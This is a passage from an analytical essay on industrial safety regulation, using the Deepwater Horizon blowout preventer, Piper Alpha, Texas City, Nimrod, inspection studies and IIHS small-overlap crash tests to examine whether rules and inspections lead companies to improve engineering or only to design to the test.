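A second channel helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If either channel can stop the process by itself and both are tested yearly, the probability that the system fails when needed drops to about 0.0001. But if a tenth of the faults affect both channels, for example because one technician wired both incorrectly, the probability is about 0.001.

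### Fewer demands or a better switch

The accident rate is the number of demands multiplied by the probability that the system fails. The table shows the result for the same equipment:

| How often the system has to act | Tests | Probability of failure | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | Every 5 years | 0.044 | One in about 230 years |
| Once in 10 years | Every year | 0.009 | One in about 1,100 years |
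| Once in 100 years | Every 5 years | 0.044 | One in about 2,300 years |
| Once in 100 years | Every year | 0.009 | One in about 11,000 years |

Better cooling or a less reactive chemical could reduce how often the plant needs its emergency shutdown system from once in ten years to once in 100. If the system is tested yearly, this would lower the accident rate to one in about 11,000 years. The owner could get the same result by leaving the process unchanged and making the shutdown system ten times as reliable.

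A rule based only on the switch gives no credit for the upstream work. Suppose the law requires level 2. A plant with one demand in 100 years and a test every five years would break the rule, even though it has half as many accidents as a compliant plant with one demand in ten years and yearly tests. If the first plant's owner paid for yearly tests by abandoning the work that kept demands low, the plant would comply, but its accident rate would double. The rule would backfire in the same way as in the earlier example, where an engineering team neglects one hazard to meet a requirement about another.

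Companies can avoid this by starting from a target accident rate, as in the common method called layers of protection analysis. Suppose the target is one accident in 10,000 years. If the plant needs its shutdown system once in ten years, the system can be allowed to fail once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the plant needs it only once in 100 years, the system can be allowed to fail once in every 100 times. The owner can then choose whether to make the system more reliable or to need it less often, depending on which is cheaper.

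The weakness of this method is that a company has to estimate its own demands, and the estimate depends on which events it counts. In 2009 Transocean, an offshore drilling contractor, recorded 71 kicks, which are unwanted flows of oil, gas or water into a well. In six of them, mud and gas escaped onto the rig. Counting only those six gives about 0.05 incidents per rig, while counting every kick gives 0.6, a difference of more than one integrity level.

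Norway's oil industry wrote a guideline with fixed minimum levels for common safety functions, partly to avoid such inconsistencies, and the country's regulations refer to it. A fixed level is easier to check, but it means a company gains less from reducing the demands on its safety functions.

### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean drilling rig, and exploded. The accident killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and the well flowed for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*.

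The rig's last protection was its blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well at the seabed. Some valves could close around the drill pipe. Another, the blind shear ram, had two blades that could cut the pipe and then seal the well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes this ram as a device of last resort.

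The crew could operate the preventer from the rig. It also had an automatic function in case a fire or explosion cut it off from the crew. Two control pods, each with two computers, monitored for loss of power and communication from the rig, loss of communication between the pods, and loss of hydraulic pressure. If all three occurred, the pods would use batteries and stored fluid to close the blind shear ram. Any one of the four computers should have been able to do this alone.

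US rules required a blowout preventer with blind shear rams and two control pods. They did not require the automatic function on a rig of this type, so installing it went beyond the minimum. But neither the rules nor industry guidance required anyone to test the function.

The rules required weekly tests of the blowout preventer's main components. The blind shear ram had a low-pressure setting for an empty well and a high-pressure setting for cutting pipe, each with its own valve. A crew could pass the weekly test using only the low-pressure setting, so the valve needed in an emergency might never be tested. Frequent high-pressure tests could wear out the ram, but the Chemical Safety Board thought occasional ones would be worthwhile.

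### What the regulator had learned before the accident

The Minerals Management Service, then the offshore regulator, had reason to doubt the device. In 2002 it commissioned WEST Engineering Services, a consultancy, to find out whether rigs could cut their own drill pipe under the most demanding conditions they expected. In seven of the 14 cases WEST examined, companies had chosen not to test this. According to *Review of Shear Ram Capabilities*, a summary from the current regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, five of the other seven rigs cut the pipe and sealed the well in workshop tests. Once WEST allowed for operating conditions, the figure was three of six.

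gCaptain later reported that only three of 14 newly built rigs had preventers that could cut the pipe at the equipment's maximum depth. That figure matches WEST's results only if the untested rigs count as failures, and some of them might have passed.

Cost helps to explain the lack of tests. Drilling Contractor (2013) put the usual price at $200,000 to $400,000 each. Companies often relied on a calculation instead:

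force needed = 0.577 × strength of the steel × area of steel to cut

The formula gives a shearing force of about 467,000 pounds for a pipe with six square inches of steel in cross-section and a strength of 135,000 pounds per square inch. It does not account for the pipe's position between the blades, which mattered at Macondo.

A second study for the regulator, in 2003, recommended automatic functions like the Deepwater Horizon's for similar rigs and found that some of those rigs had none. It also warned that crews had no way to check them, so "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed". The regulator required the automatic function only after the accident.

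### Why the ram did not seal the well

The Chemical Safety Board found wiring faults in both control pods. In one, missing or disconnected wires falsely indicated that the rig had lost power and communication, so the pod kept checking for the other conditions until its main battery ran down, some time before the accident.

In the other pod, the fault was in the valve that would close the blind shear ram at high pressure. Either of its two electric coils could open the valve, but incorrect wiring made them work against each other, so the valve would have stayed shut if both had received power. A smaller battery had probably failed, however, so only one coil received power and the valve opened.

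The ram probably started to close on April 20, but the drill pipe was in the wrong place. A few minutes earlier, the crew had closed another ram around the pipe and stopped the flow. Pressure inside the pipe was then much higher than outside, which probably bent it. Part of the pipe lay beyond the blades, so the ram punctured it without cutting all the way through, and oil began to flow again.

This account is disputed. Drilling Contractor noted that other investigations had assumed the pipe bent days later. A BP spokesman said the board relied on "flawed assumptions" in concluding that the automatic function worked, according to *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* in the Fort Worth Business Press. The board called its version the most likely one and did not rule out every alternative.

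If the board is right, perfect wiring and fresh batteries would not have sealed the well that night. But if the automatic function failed and the pipe bent later, better maintenance might have stopped the spill on the first evening.

### Reliance on one device

On either account, too much depended on the preventer. BP and Transocean staff had misread a pressure test and believed cement had sealed the bottom of the well. The crew then removed heavy drilling mud, whose weight had been holding back the oil, before adding a second cement plug. That left the preventer as the only physical barrier that could contain the well.

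Both companies' internal standards required two barriers, but the companies counted an open blowout preventer as one of them, assuming that the crew or the automatic function could close it. The board's simulation suggests that oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:51 p.m. The crew first tried to close the preventer at about 9:43, after the flow had reached the rig. Sound cement, a correct reading of the test or an earlier response could have prevented the emergency or made it much easier to control.

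This partly resembles Thierer's "false baseline of safety", because having a preventer seems to have made a risky plan look acceptable. However, the companies set the two-barrier policy themselves, and the board's evidence does not show that they would have taken more care with the cement if the law had not required a preventer.

### Weak rules and weak enforcement

The untested automatic function is mainly evidence of a gap in the rules rather than of lax enforcement. The regulator had not turned its consultants' warnings into a requirement, so an inspector could have enforced every required preventer test and still missed both wiring faults.

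The companies also failed to follow stricter standards that already existed. The manufacturer's factory test would have revealed both faults. Transocean had its own instructions for testing rebuilt valves, but neither the company nor the board could find a record of such a test on the faulty valve. Transocean's manual required the blind shear ram to cut the heaviest drill pipe on the rig and seal the well in one operation. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used 6⅝-inch pipe, which exceeded the ram's published limits. The crew had a two-step manual procedure for cutting it, but the automatic function could not do both steps. BP called for a documented risk assessment of such limits, but the board found none.

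These failures count against the first step of Thierer's argument, that companies would do more than a rule requires if left alone. BP and Transocean set themselves stricter requirements and then did not reliably meet them. Both also worked in countries whose laws required companies to identify safety-critical equipment and show that it would work. In the Gulf of Mexico, where US law did not require this, the board concluded that neither company had voluntarily paid enough attention to such equipment. This is only one accident, but it suggests that even large, experienced companies may do less where the law requires less.

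### How the well-control rules changed

The first new rules, issued within months of the accident, required an automatic function on rigs like the Deepwater Horizon and a test of it both on the rig and at the seabed. The regulator believed that all such rigs already had this function, so the testing requirement probably had more effect than the equipment requirement.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that a weak test could satisfy the new rule. If a crew cut the power and hydraulic supply and the ram closed, the system passed, even if only one of its four computers worked. The manufacturer's factory test checked each computer separately. The weaker test could therefore hide the same kind of faults, much as a routine test at BP's Texas City refinery had hidden a defective alarm. The board said in *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014)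 that a similar accident could still happen.

The Well Control Rule of 2016 made several of the investigators' recommendations mandatory. Its requirements included two shear rams on seabed blowout preventers and, after a delay, equipment to centre the pipe while the rams cut it.

A second shear ram adds less safety than it appears to. It may fail for the same reason as the first, and an automatic function may not be able to operate both. If it replaces a pipe ram, it may reduce one risk and increase another. After Macondo, a British review panel advised against setting a fixed number of shear rams. It thought the choice should depend on the well, and that companies should give priority to the primary methods of well control so that they rarely needed the blowout preventer.

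In 2019 the regulator, BSEE, eased parts of the 2016 rule. Its *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) revised requirements for blowout preventers, well design, cementing and real-time monitoring. SPE's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout-Preventer and Well-Control Regulations* reported the agency's claim that the changes removed unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. Under the next administration, the Interior Department, which oversees BSEE, said the 2019 rule had weakened some safety provisions.

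The department reversed some of those changes in 2023. Preventers must now always be able to close and seal the well at the highest surface pressure the operator expects. Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October* lists several other requirements:

- Companies must report equipment failures to the regulator as well as to a designated third party, and start investigating within 90 days.
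- Remotely operated vehicles must be able to open and close each shear ram.
- If the regulator cannot witness a preventer test, the company must send it the results within 72 hours.

Reporting equipment failures may do more for future engineering than the sealing requirement itself, because it shows the regulator how often they happen in use. Compliance with the sealing requirement is also hard to verify. BSEE (2023) acknowledged that every study of shear rams since Macondo had tested them without oil or gas flowing through the well. In a real blowout, the ram has to cut the pipe while fluid rushes past it at high pressure, and the agency was still looking for laboratories that could reproduce those conditions.

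## Written safety programmes and the effect of inspection

After the Macondo blowout, American regulators lengthened the list of equipment that an offshore well must have. A list can cover only the failures that its writers expect. A management rule instead requires each company to find its own hazards and justify its controls. In principle, this prevents the company from just working through somebody else's checklist, but it may write its own and do nothing beyond it.

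Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, give two examples from the chemical industry. A section of the US Clean Air Act requires plants to plan for accidents, and a trade association requires similar planning from its members through its Responsible Care programme. Both are meant to improve engineering by changing how managers run the company.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

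On July 6, 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a fire that killed 167 people. The night shift had restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework. The platform's system of written maintenance permits should have warned them.

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that complying with detailed regulations had not been enough to ensure safety. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) illustrates this with the platform's water sprays. The regulations required the sprays to cover the whole production deck, but the pumps could lift only a limited amount of seawater to that height. The operator therefore used fine nozzles to spread the water thinly, and corrosion kept blocking them. Inspectors had the blocked nozzles cleared at each visit, but others were blocked by the next one.

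Only a few areas needed drenching. A company free to choose its own method could have protected those areas better by pointing larger nozzles at them, which would also have clogged less often. Even clean nozzles might not have saved the platform, because the crew had switched the fire pumps to manual start to protect divers working near the water intakes.

Britain responded with regulations in 1992 that required a safety case for every offshore installation. Some onshore chemical sites had already had to produce similar documents under rules from 1984, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. In an offshore safety case, the operator must:

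1. describe the installation and the way the company manages it;
2. identify every hazard that could cause a major accident;
3. assess the risks and show that its controls reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable;
4. explain how it will check that the controls keep working.

The operator submits its safety case to the regulator, originally the Health and Safety Executive. The regulator's specialists assess it and can ask for more evidence or reject it. The installation may not operate without an accepted case. Inspectors later visit to check whether the operator is doing what it promised. The operator must also revise the case when the installation changes significantly.

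A company that has to persuade a sceptical regulator that its controls are adequate has an incentive to do engineering that no rule describes. The incentive is stronger when the regulator's specialists understand the installation well and are willing to reject a weak argument.

### The American process safety standard

In the same year, the United States Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a management rule for chemical plants and refineries, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The rule aimed to protect workers by preventing chemical accidents or limiting their consequences. It applies to processes that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid.

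The central requirement is a process hazard analysis. A team, including someone who knows the process from experience, identifies what could go wrong, what controls exist and what would happen if those controls failed. The company must act on the team's findings promptly and update the analysis at least every five years.

Other parts of the standard deal with ways a safe plant can become dangerous over time. OSHA's guide to the rule, *Process Safety Management*, lists them as separate elements. "Mechanical integrity" requires the company to inspect and test important equipment, and "management of change" requires it to review the safety of a modification before making it. The company must also investigate incidents, train its workers and audit its own compliance every three years.

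The American standard and the British safety case both leave most engineering decisions to the company, but they give the regulator different roles:

| | British offshore safety case | US process safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | An argument that the installation's risks are acceptably low | A hazard analysis, with written procedures and records |
| Before operation | The regulator must accept the case | OSHA does not approve the analysis |
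| During operation | Inspectors compare the installation with its case | OSHA may inspect the plant and its records, and fine the company |

An American plant keeps its analysis on site, so if OSHA never inspects, people outside the company may never find out whether it is any good.

### Texas City: audits that found the problems

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *API OSHA Recommendation*, three relief valves opened to protect the tower and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases. The drum's vent stack was open to the air. Liquid filled the drum, shot out of the stack and exploded, injuring 180 people and killing 15, all of them in or near temporary trailers. The closest trailer was 121 feet from the drum.

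Most refineries would have connected the drum to a flare, which burns escaping gas at a safe distance. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, Oil & Gas Journal reported in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, cost discouraged managers from replacing the drum. After BP took over the refinery in 1999, BP's chief executive ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries.

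The board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that OSHA also had a chance to remove this hazard. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, but it later dropped the citation, and the owner never connected that drum to a flare. A simple design rule against venting flammable liquid to the open air might have achieved more here than the management rule.

The process safety standard did require a hazard analysis of the unit. The refinery carried one out and updated it twice, but the analysis did not deal properly with the danger of overfilling the tower. BP's own audits and investigations had already identified many of the wider problems behind the accident. The company had therefore done much of the checking that a management rule requires, but it breached the standard by failing to fix the problems it found. After the explosion, OSHA found more than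 300 violations and fined BP $21 million.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries. It found that the company's audits concentrated on whether the management systems required by law existed. BP did not use the audits to find out whether those systems made the refineries safer, or how the refineries compared with the best in the industry. This is close to Thierer's prediction that companies will treat the legal minimum as the goal.

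BP also relied on the wrong statistics. Izundu's report on the panel in Oil & Gas Journal quoted its finding that managers took falling personal injury rates as a sign that the refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains. A refinery might have 20 of these a year and a major explosion once in 50 years. It could halve its injuries while the chance of an explosion tripled, and the annual figures would show only the improvement.

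The regulator made a similar mistake. OSHA used injury rates to choose many of the workplaces it inspected, and the board said this had drawn attention away from facilities where a catastrophe was possible, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. OSHA had visited Texas City after earlier deaths but had not given priority to planned inspections under the process safety standard. A management rule depends heavily on such inspections, because an inspector can't judge a hazard analysis from injury rates.

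AIHA (2025), an association of occupational health specialists, reported on the accident's twentieth anniversary that the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from it. That is a good sign, but closing a recommendation means that an organisation took an agreed step, and doesn't measure how much less likely a refinery explosion has become.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case that should have identified this danger.

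The Ministry of Defence had commissioned the Nimrod's safety case from BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss of the aircraft, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

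His main criticism was that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The team mostly collected old design documents that supported this view and did little new analysis. Human Factors 101 notes that the team's task was to demonstrate that the Nimrod was safe, rather than to look for gaps in its safety.

Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire. Suppose a fleet flies 300,000 hours without one. If the true rate were one in 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing no fires would be exp(−3), or about 5 percent. The record is just about compatible with that rate, which is 10,000 times the limit that American regulators set for catastrophic failures in airliners. The Nimrod's record was also less reassuring than it looked. In a speech to the *Piper 25* oil and gas conference,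 Haddon-Cave pointed out that the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks, was ageing and had been flying more intensively since the late 1990s.

The team's records showed that the work was unfinished. BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. BAE did not tell the ministry how large these gaps were. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports, and the ministry accepted it.

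The ministry was in effect both the operator and the regulator, so no outside body had to accept the safety case before the aircraft could fly. A North Sea operator, by contrast, has to convince people outside the company. Britain set up a separate regulator for military aviation after the review.

The Nimrod safety case shows that a required document can give false reassurance, but not that the requirement backfired. The hot duct was in the aircraft long before anyone wrote the safety case, and a ministry that thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would probably not have looked for it unless required to. The requirement would have backfired if officials had cancelled a more useful inspection because they trusted the safety case.

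In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a later lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned against "paper safety" and suggested renaming the safety case a "risk case". Someone writing a risk case starts by looking for what could go wrong, but the new name will not help much if the writer still expects to be paid for a reassuring answer. The British military's manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, now has a chapter on the mistakes made with Nimrod and similar traps.

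### Work that demonstrates safety and work that produces it

Texas City and Nimrod both illustrate a distinction that *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) makes between two things organisations tend to confuse. "Safety work" is everything an organisation does for the stated purpose of managing safety, such as audits, training records and risk assessments. The "safety of work" is whether people avoid getting hurt. Because this is very hard to measure, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead.

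Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds, which *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of their approach, lists as follows:

- Social work affirms that the organisation values safety.
- Demonstrated work proves safety to outsiders, including regulators.
- Administrative work sets rules and makes sure that people follow them.
- Physical work changes the workplace itself.

An audit report that recorded the open stack on the Texas City drum was administrative work. It would have made the refinery safer only if somebody had then paid for the physical work of connecting the drum to a flare.

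*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety staff concentrate on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and find it harder to make physical changes in their organisations. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and managers' other goals took priority over their advice. This may be one reason why a management rule produces more documents than equipment, since the safety department can write a plan by itself but usually needs another department's money to change the plant.

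Rae and Provan see some use in this paperwork. Organisations need some way to make sense of uncertain risks, and they could not operate without convincing customers, regulators and the public that they are doing enough. A regulator, however, risks rewarding the most convincing display. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session on the website of the Australian workplace regulator Comcare, inspectors were asked to consider what evidence they have that regulating management systems changes what happens on the front line.

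### What random inspections changed

Comparing inspected workplaces with others does not answer that question reliably. Regulators often visit workplaces where they expect trouble, so an inspected factory may have more injuries than its neighbours even if the inspection helped. If the visit follows an unusually bad year, injuries will probably fall afterwards even if the inspector did nothing. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can therefore be highly inaccurate, and recommends studying inspections that a regulator assigns at random.

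California's workplace safety regulator chooses some of its inspections at random in industries with many injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The published confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and from about 8 to 40 percent for their cost, so inspections fairly clearly reduced both, but by an uncertain amount. The study found no sign that inspected companies lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

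The study used data from 1996 to 2006 and was not quite a randomised experiment. According to a US Department of Labor appraisal with the same title as the study, Levine and colleagues did not have the original list from which the regulator drew its sample. They therefore matched each inspected company with one in the same industry and region that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. Some of the matched companies might have been on the list without being inspected. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate, but it was reassured that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

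Every company in the study had to obey the same safety rules, whether or not an inspector came, so the study measures what enforcement adds to a rule. It does not compare companies with and without a legal minimum. The result still counts against the assumption that companies would do at least as much as the law requires if left alone. If all of them had already been well above the minimum, an inspection would probably have made little difference.

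The workplaces also differed from those where a single failure can kill dozens of people. An inspector who is good at spotting an unguarded saw may not notice that a hazard analysis has left out the risk of overfilling a tower.

### Publicised penalties

An inspection can also affect companies the inspector never visits. In 2009 OSHA adopted a policy of sending a press release to local news outlets and trade publications whenever a workplace's violations led to a fine of at least $40,000.

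The cutoff made it possible to estimate the effect of publicity. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would appear in a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examined other nearby workplaces in the same industry. If their compliance improved more after a fine just above the cutoff than after one just below, the press release is the likely cause.

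Compliance improved substantially, and the other workplaces had fewer injuries. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) put the improvement within 50 kilometres at 75 percent of what OSHA would have achieved by inspecting each workplace. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. He calculated that figure using several assumptions, as he told Safety+Health (*‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020), and it partly reflects how many similar workplaces are near a typical offender.

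Johnson's evidence suggests employers mainly worried that their own workers might demand better conditions or leave. Press releases had a larger effect where unions were strong and where local newspapers were healthy enough to report the story. Both have been declining in the United States, so press releases may now have less effect, according to an American Economic Association interview with Johnson.

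In the earlier spending model, publicity increases the share of the harm that a company expects to bear. This could also encourage work beyond the minimum, since workers and customers may care about dangers that no rule covers. But OSHA publicised violations of existing rules, so an employer could avoid a bad headline by just meeting the minimum, and Johnson measured compliance with those same rules.

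### Planning laws and changes to the process

Studies of inspections and publicity show that companies injure fewer people when the rules are enforced, but they do not show how companies achieve this. An employer may have designed a safer machine, or it may have put back a guard that had been removed. Research on pollution gives more direct evidence about engineering, because American factories have to report both their releases of toxic chemicals and the steps they take to reduce them.

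Several US states passed laws requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it. Massachusetts, for example, requires a plan but lets companies decide whether to carry it out. If management rules produced only paperwork, laws like this should have had no effect.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, examined just over 31,000 factories and the planning laws of 14 states. Releases fell more at factories subject to such a law than at others, and those factories were also more likely to report source reduction, which means preventing waste instead of treating it afterwards. Source reduction is the pollution equivalent of removing a hazard from a chemical plant, so this is some of the best evidence that a management rule can lead a company to change its process.

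Using data on nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* estimated that state pollution prevention programmes reduced toxic releases by 11 to 15 percent.

It is less clear whether such gains last. A factory's first plan may identify cheap savings, such as fixing a leaking valve or replacing a wasteful cleaning method, while later plans may just repeat the first. A larger average fall in releases could come mostly from those early savings. To find out, researchers would need to measure the effect in each year after a law began and check whether factories kept making new kinds of changes once the easy ones ran out.

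The type of change a factory makes also matters. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* compared the target chemicals of source reduction projects with other chemicals at the same factory and with the same chemicals at other factories in the industry. The average project reduced releases of its target chemicals by 9 to 16 percent in its first year. Projects that changed the raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control had no detectable effect. A factory could therefore satisfy a planning law with a plan made up of inventory projects and still release as much as before.

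These figures also rely on factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* cautions that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulator can verify them. A factory that measures its chemicals properly for the first time may find releases it had never counted, while one that learns which estimates nobody checks may under-report them.

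### The missing evidence on safety cases

Nobody has produced comparable figures for safety cases, which companies in several hazardous industries must submit to a regulator (Sujan et al., 2016). Sujan and colleagues reviewed how different industries use safety cases and cited earlier studies that found little evidence of how well they work as a tool for oversight. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins likewise found little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases.

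Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the Baker panel, has been one of the main critics of safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them, as the Nimrod team did. In *Review of Leveson Paper*, a response published by the Chemical Safety Board, Wilkinson objected that she had given too much attention to Nimrod and too little to research that favoured safety cases. He said that published data from the North Sea did not support her criticism of their use offshore.

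An improvement in the North Sea would be hard to attribute to the safety case alone. Britain moved offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time, and 167 people had recently died on a platform much like those other companies operated. The rules also applied to every installation, so there was no similar group without safety cases to use as a comparison.

A regulator could still test parts of the system, for instance by choosing half of the safety cases at random and having an independent team look for hazards that the operator had missed. If the operators whose cases were checked this way then made more physical changes and had fewer leaks than the rest, the regulator would know that outside challenge was worth paying for. Leaks are common enough to compare between the two groups, and they are much more closely linked to the causes of explosions than minor injuries such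 as twisted ankles are.

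## Car crash tests: designing to the test

For several years, an American testing organisation ran one of its crash tests only on the driver's side of cars. Each model therefore had a tested side and an untested side, built by the same company for the same buyers. This gives researchers a closer comparison than they had for North Sea platforms, which they could not compare with similar platforms that had no safety case.

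### Federal standards and published ratings

The first federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1968. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards and may not sell a model they cannot certify.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, also rates cars with up to five stars through its New Car Assessment Program. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, began its own crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs that went beyond federal requirements. It rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives awards to the best. A company can legally sell a car with a poor rating, but many buyers look at ratings, and manufacturers covet five stars, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.

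A federal standard and a safety rating can apply to the same part of a car. In 2009, NHTSA updated its roof strength standard and IIHS introduced a roof strength test. To earn a good rating, a roof had to withstand a force of at least four times the vehicle's weight before crushing by five inches. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) places the federal requirement in the low range of a marginal rating. By 2022, nearly every vehicle earned a good rating, so IIHS dropped the test.

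Manufacturers therefore seem to have gone well beyond the legal minimum, which counts against Thierer's prediction that companies stop competing on safety once a rule exists. But the gap between their designs and the minimum may have been smaller than the grades suggest, because the same paper elsewhere describes the federal requirement as similar to the standard for a good rating.

### The side that IIHS tested

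By 2012 almost all cars earned good ratings in the original frontal test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier. People were still dying in these cars, so IIHS studied the crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers involved only the front corner, as when a car clips a tree or pole.

IIHS responded with the small-overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with 25 percent of its width. The barrier often misses the frame rails, the strong beams that normally absorb much of a frontal impact, so the compartment around the occupants has to withstand more of the force.

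When IIHS began its small overlap front crash tests, only about 10 percent of cars earned a good rating and 40 percent were rated poor, according to its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Eleven of 13 small SUVs scored marginal or poor, including the Toyota RAV4, as Cars.com reported in *IIHS 2013 Toyota RAV4 Poor in Small Overlap Test*. Manufacturers reacted quickly. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

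IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one performed well enough for a good rating. The main structural measurement was intrusion, or how far the crash pushed parts of the vehicle into the space where people sit.

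| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Intrusion on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Slightly more |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Virtually the same |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more |
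| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more |

The RAV4's passenger door opened during the crash, and the pillar that held the Rogue's door tore off completely. These were the only two vehicles whose left and right sides looked different when engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their manufacturers had probably used thicker or different material on the driver's side. The Encore, by contrast, lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags.

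### Other explanations for the difference

Some of the difference could have arisen without anyone designing for the test. For example, the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. IIHS also picked vehicles that had already done well on the driver's side, so a few would probably have done worse on the other side by chance. IIHS accepted that chance could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but it is not a plausible explanation for a difference of 13 inches.

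The best evidence comes from another check IIHS made at the same time, when it ran the older 40 percent test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both vehicles did well enough for a good rating. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, was not surprised, because many models sell worldwide and countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side, where the driver sits. In the small-overlap crash, which only IIHS tested and only on the left, the RAV4 protected mainly the left side.

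Manufacturers also had a reasonable argument for strengthening the driver's side first. Some told IIHS that they could improve more models quickly that way, according to *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*, a press report archived by News Sniffer. IIHS had encouraged this as a short-term measure, but four years later Mueller said that "the short term doesn't last forever".

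The 2013 RAV4 earned a poor rating on the driver's side. The 2015 model earned a good one there but would have been rated poor on the passenger's side. Passengers seem to have missed an improvement that drivers received, but nothing in the tests suggests that Toyota weakened the passenger's side to achieve this. The neglect of the passenger's side is therefore not a backfire, and it is milder than the earlier example of an engineering team that neglects one hazard to meet a requirement about another.

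No law required any of this work. The companies were competing on safety, as Thierer wants, and still concentrated on what the test measured. Removing a legal minimum would therefore not stop companies from designing to the test if buyers relied on an equally narrow rating.

### When IIHS began rating the passenger's side

The first passenger-side ratings appeared in October 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in that group had a poor or marginal structure. Mueller said some manufacturers had clearly been "paying attention" since the 2016 study. Many cars had better passenger airbags, which seemed designed for both the new test and one the government was considering. But the 2016 study tested small SUVs, and some of the midsize cars may have been stronger all along.

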